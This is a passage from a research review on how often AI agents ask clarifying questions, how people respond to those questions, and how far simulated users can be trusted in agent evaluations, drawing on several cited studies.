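| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
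| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A question from the agent might have prevented some of the interruptions that supplied missing context, but the data don't show how many. They also don't show whether the questions the agent did ask were necessary.

Users also pushed back after about 46% of turns in SWE-chat. This pushback includes bug reports and changes of direction, so it can't all be attributed to asking too few questions. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with people about whether a message was pushback in 79% of test cases.

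There is less evidence on how people respond to clarifying questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one that asked for context. When the assistant asked for context, people replied with clarifying facts much more often, such as that a rash was itchy. With the ordinary assistant, they more often added details unprompted, changed the subject or left earlier. People seem willing to answer, at least when they have come for advice and the question is about themselves.

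### The conclusions most exposed to the simulated user

Results that depend on users correcting mistakes are the least likely to hold with real users. In the REVOIR tests with corrections, the simulated user compares each answer with the intended meaning before it responds. The people in Ask2Decide often rejected a plan without saying how to fix it, even though they could see a check of that plan. Someone without such a check may not notice the mistake. Acting first and relying on a correction will therefore probably work less well with real users than it did in simulation. How a simulated user responds also depends on the model behind it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users pushed back more when an assistant challenged their position, while one GPT-based simulated user changed its behavior much less and repeated its request instead. Simulated users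 based on another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

Estimates of how many questions an agent should ask are nearly as sensitive to how the simulated user behaves. As described earlier, limiting GPT-6 Astra to one question did far more harm with a reserved simulated user than with a forthcoming one. The measured benefit of a question also holds only if the user knows the answer and gives it correctly. A model trained on such replies may learn to ask questions that only a well-informed simulated user can answer, so the test that M R and colleagues ran with 76 people is more useful than another simulated benchmark.

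Findings that agents fail to ask are more reliable, because they don't depend on how the user replies. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators compared vague queries with their complete versions. Each judged that a question was needed for at least 96% of the queries in one set and 100% in another. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question for about 2% or fewer. Seeing the complete versions made gaps easier for the annotators to notice, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

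Simulated users are only partly reliable for comparing agents. Testing every agent with the same simulated user removes one source of variation, but an agent may work better with one simulated user than with another, so small differences in rank are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.
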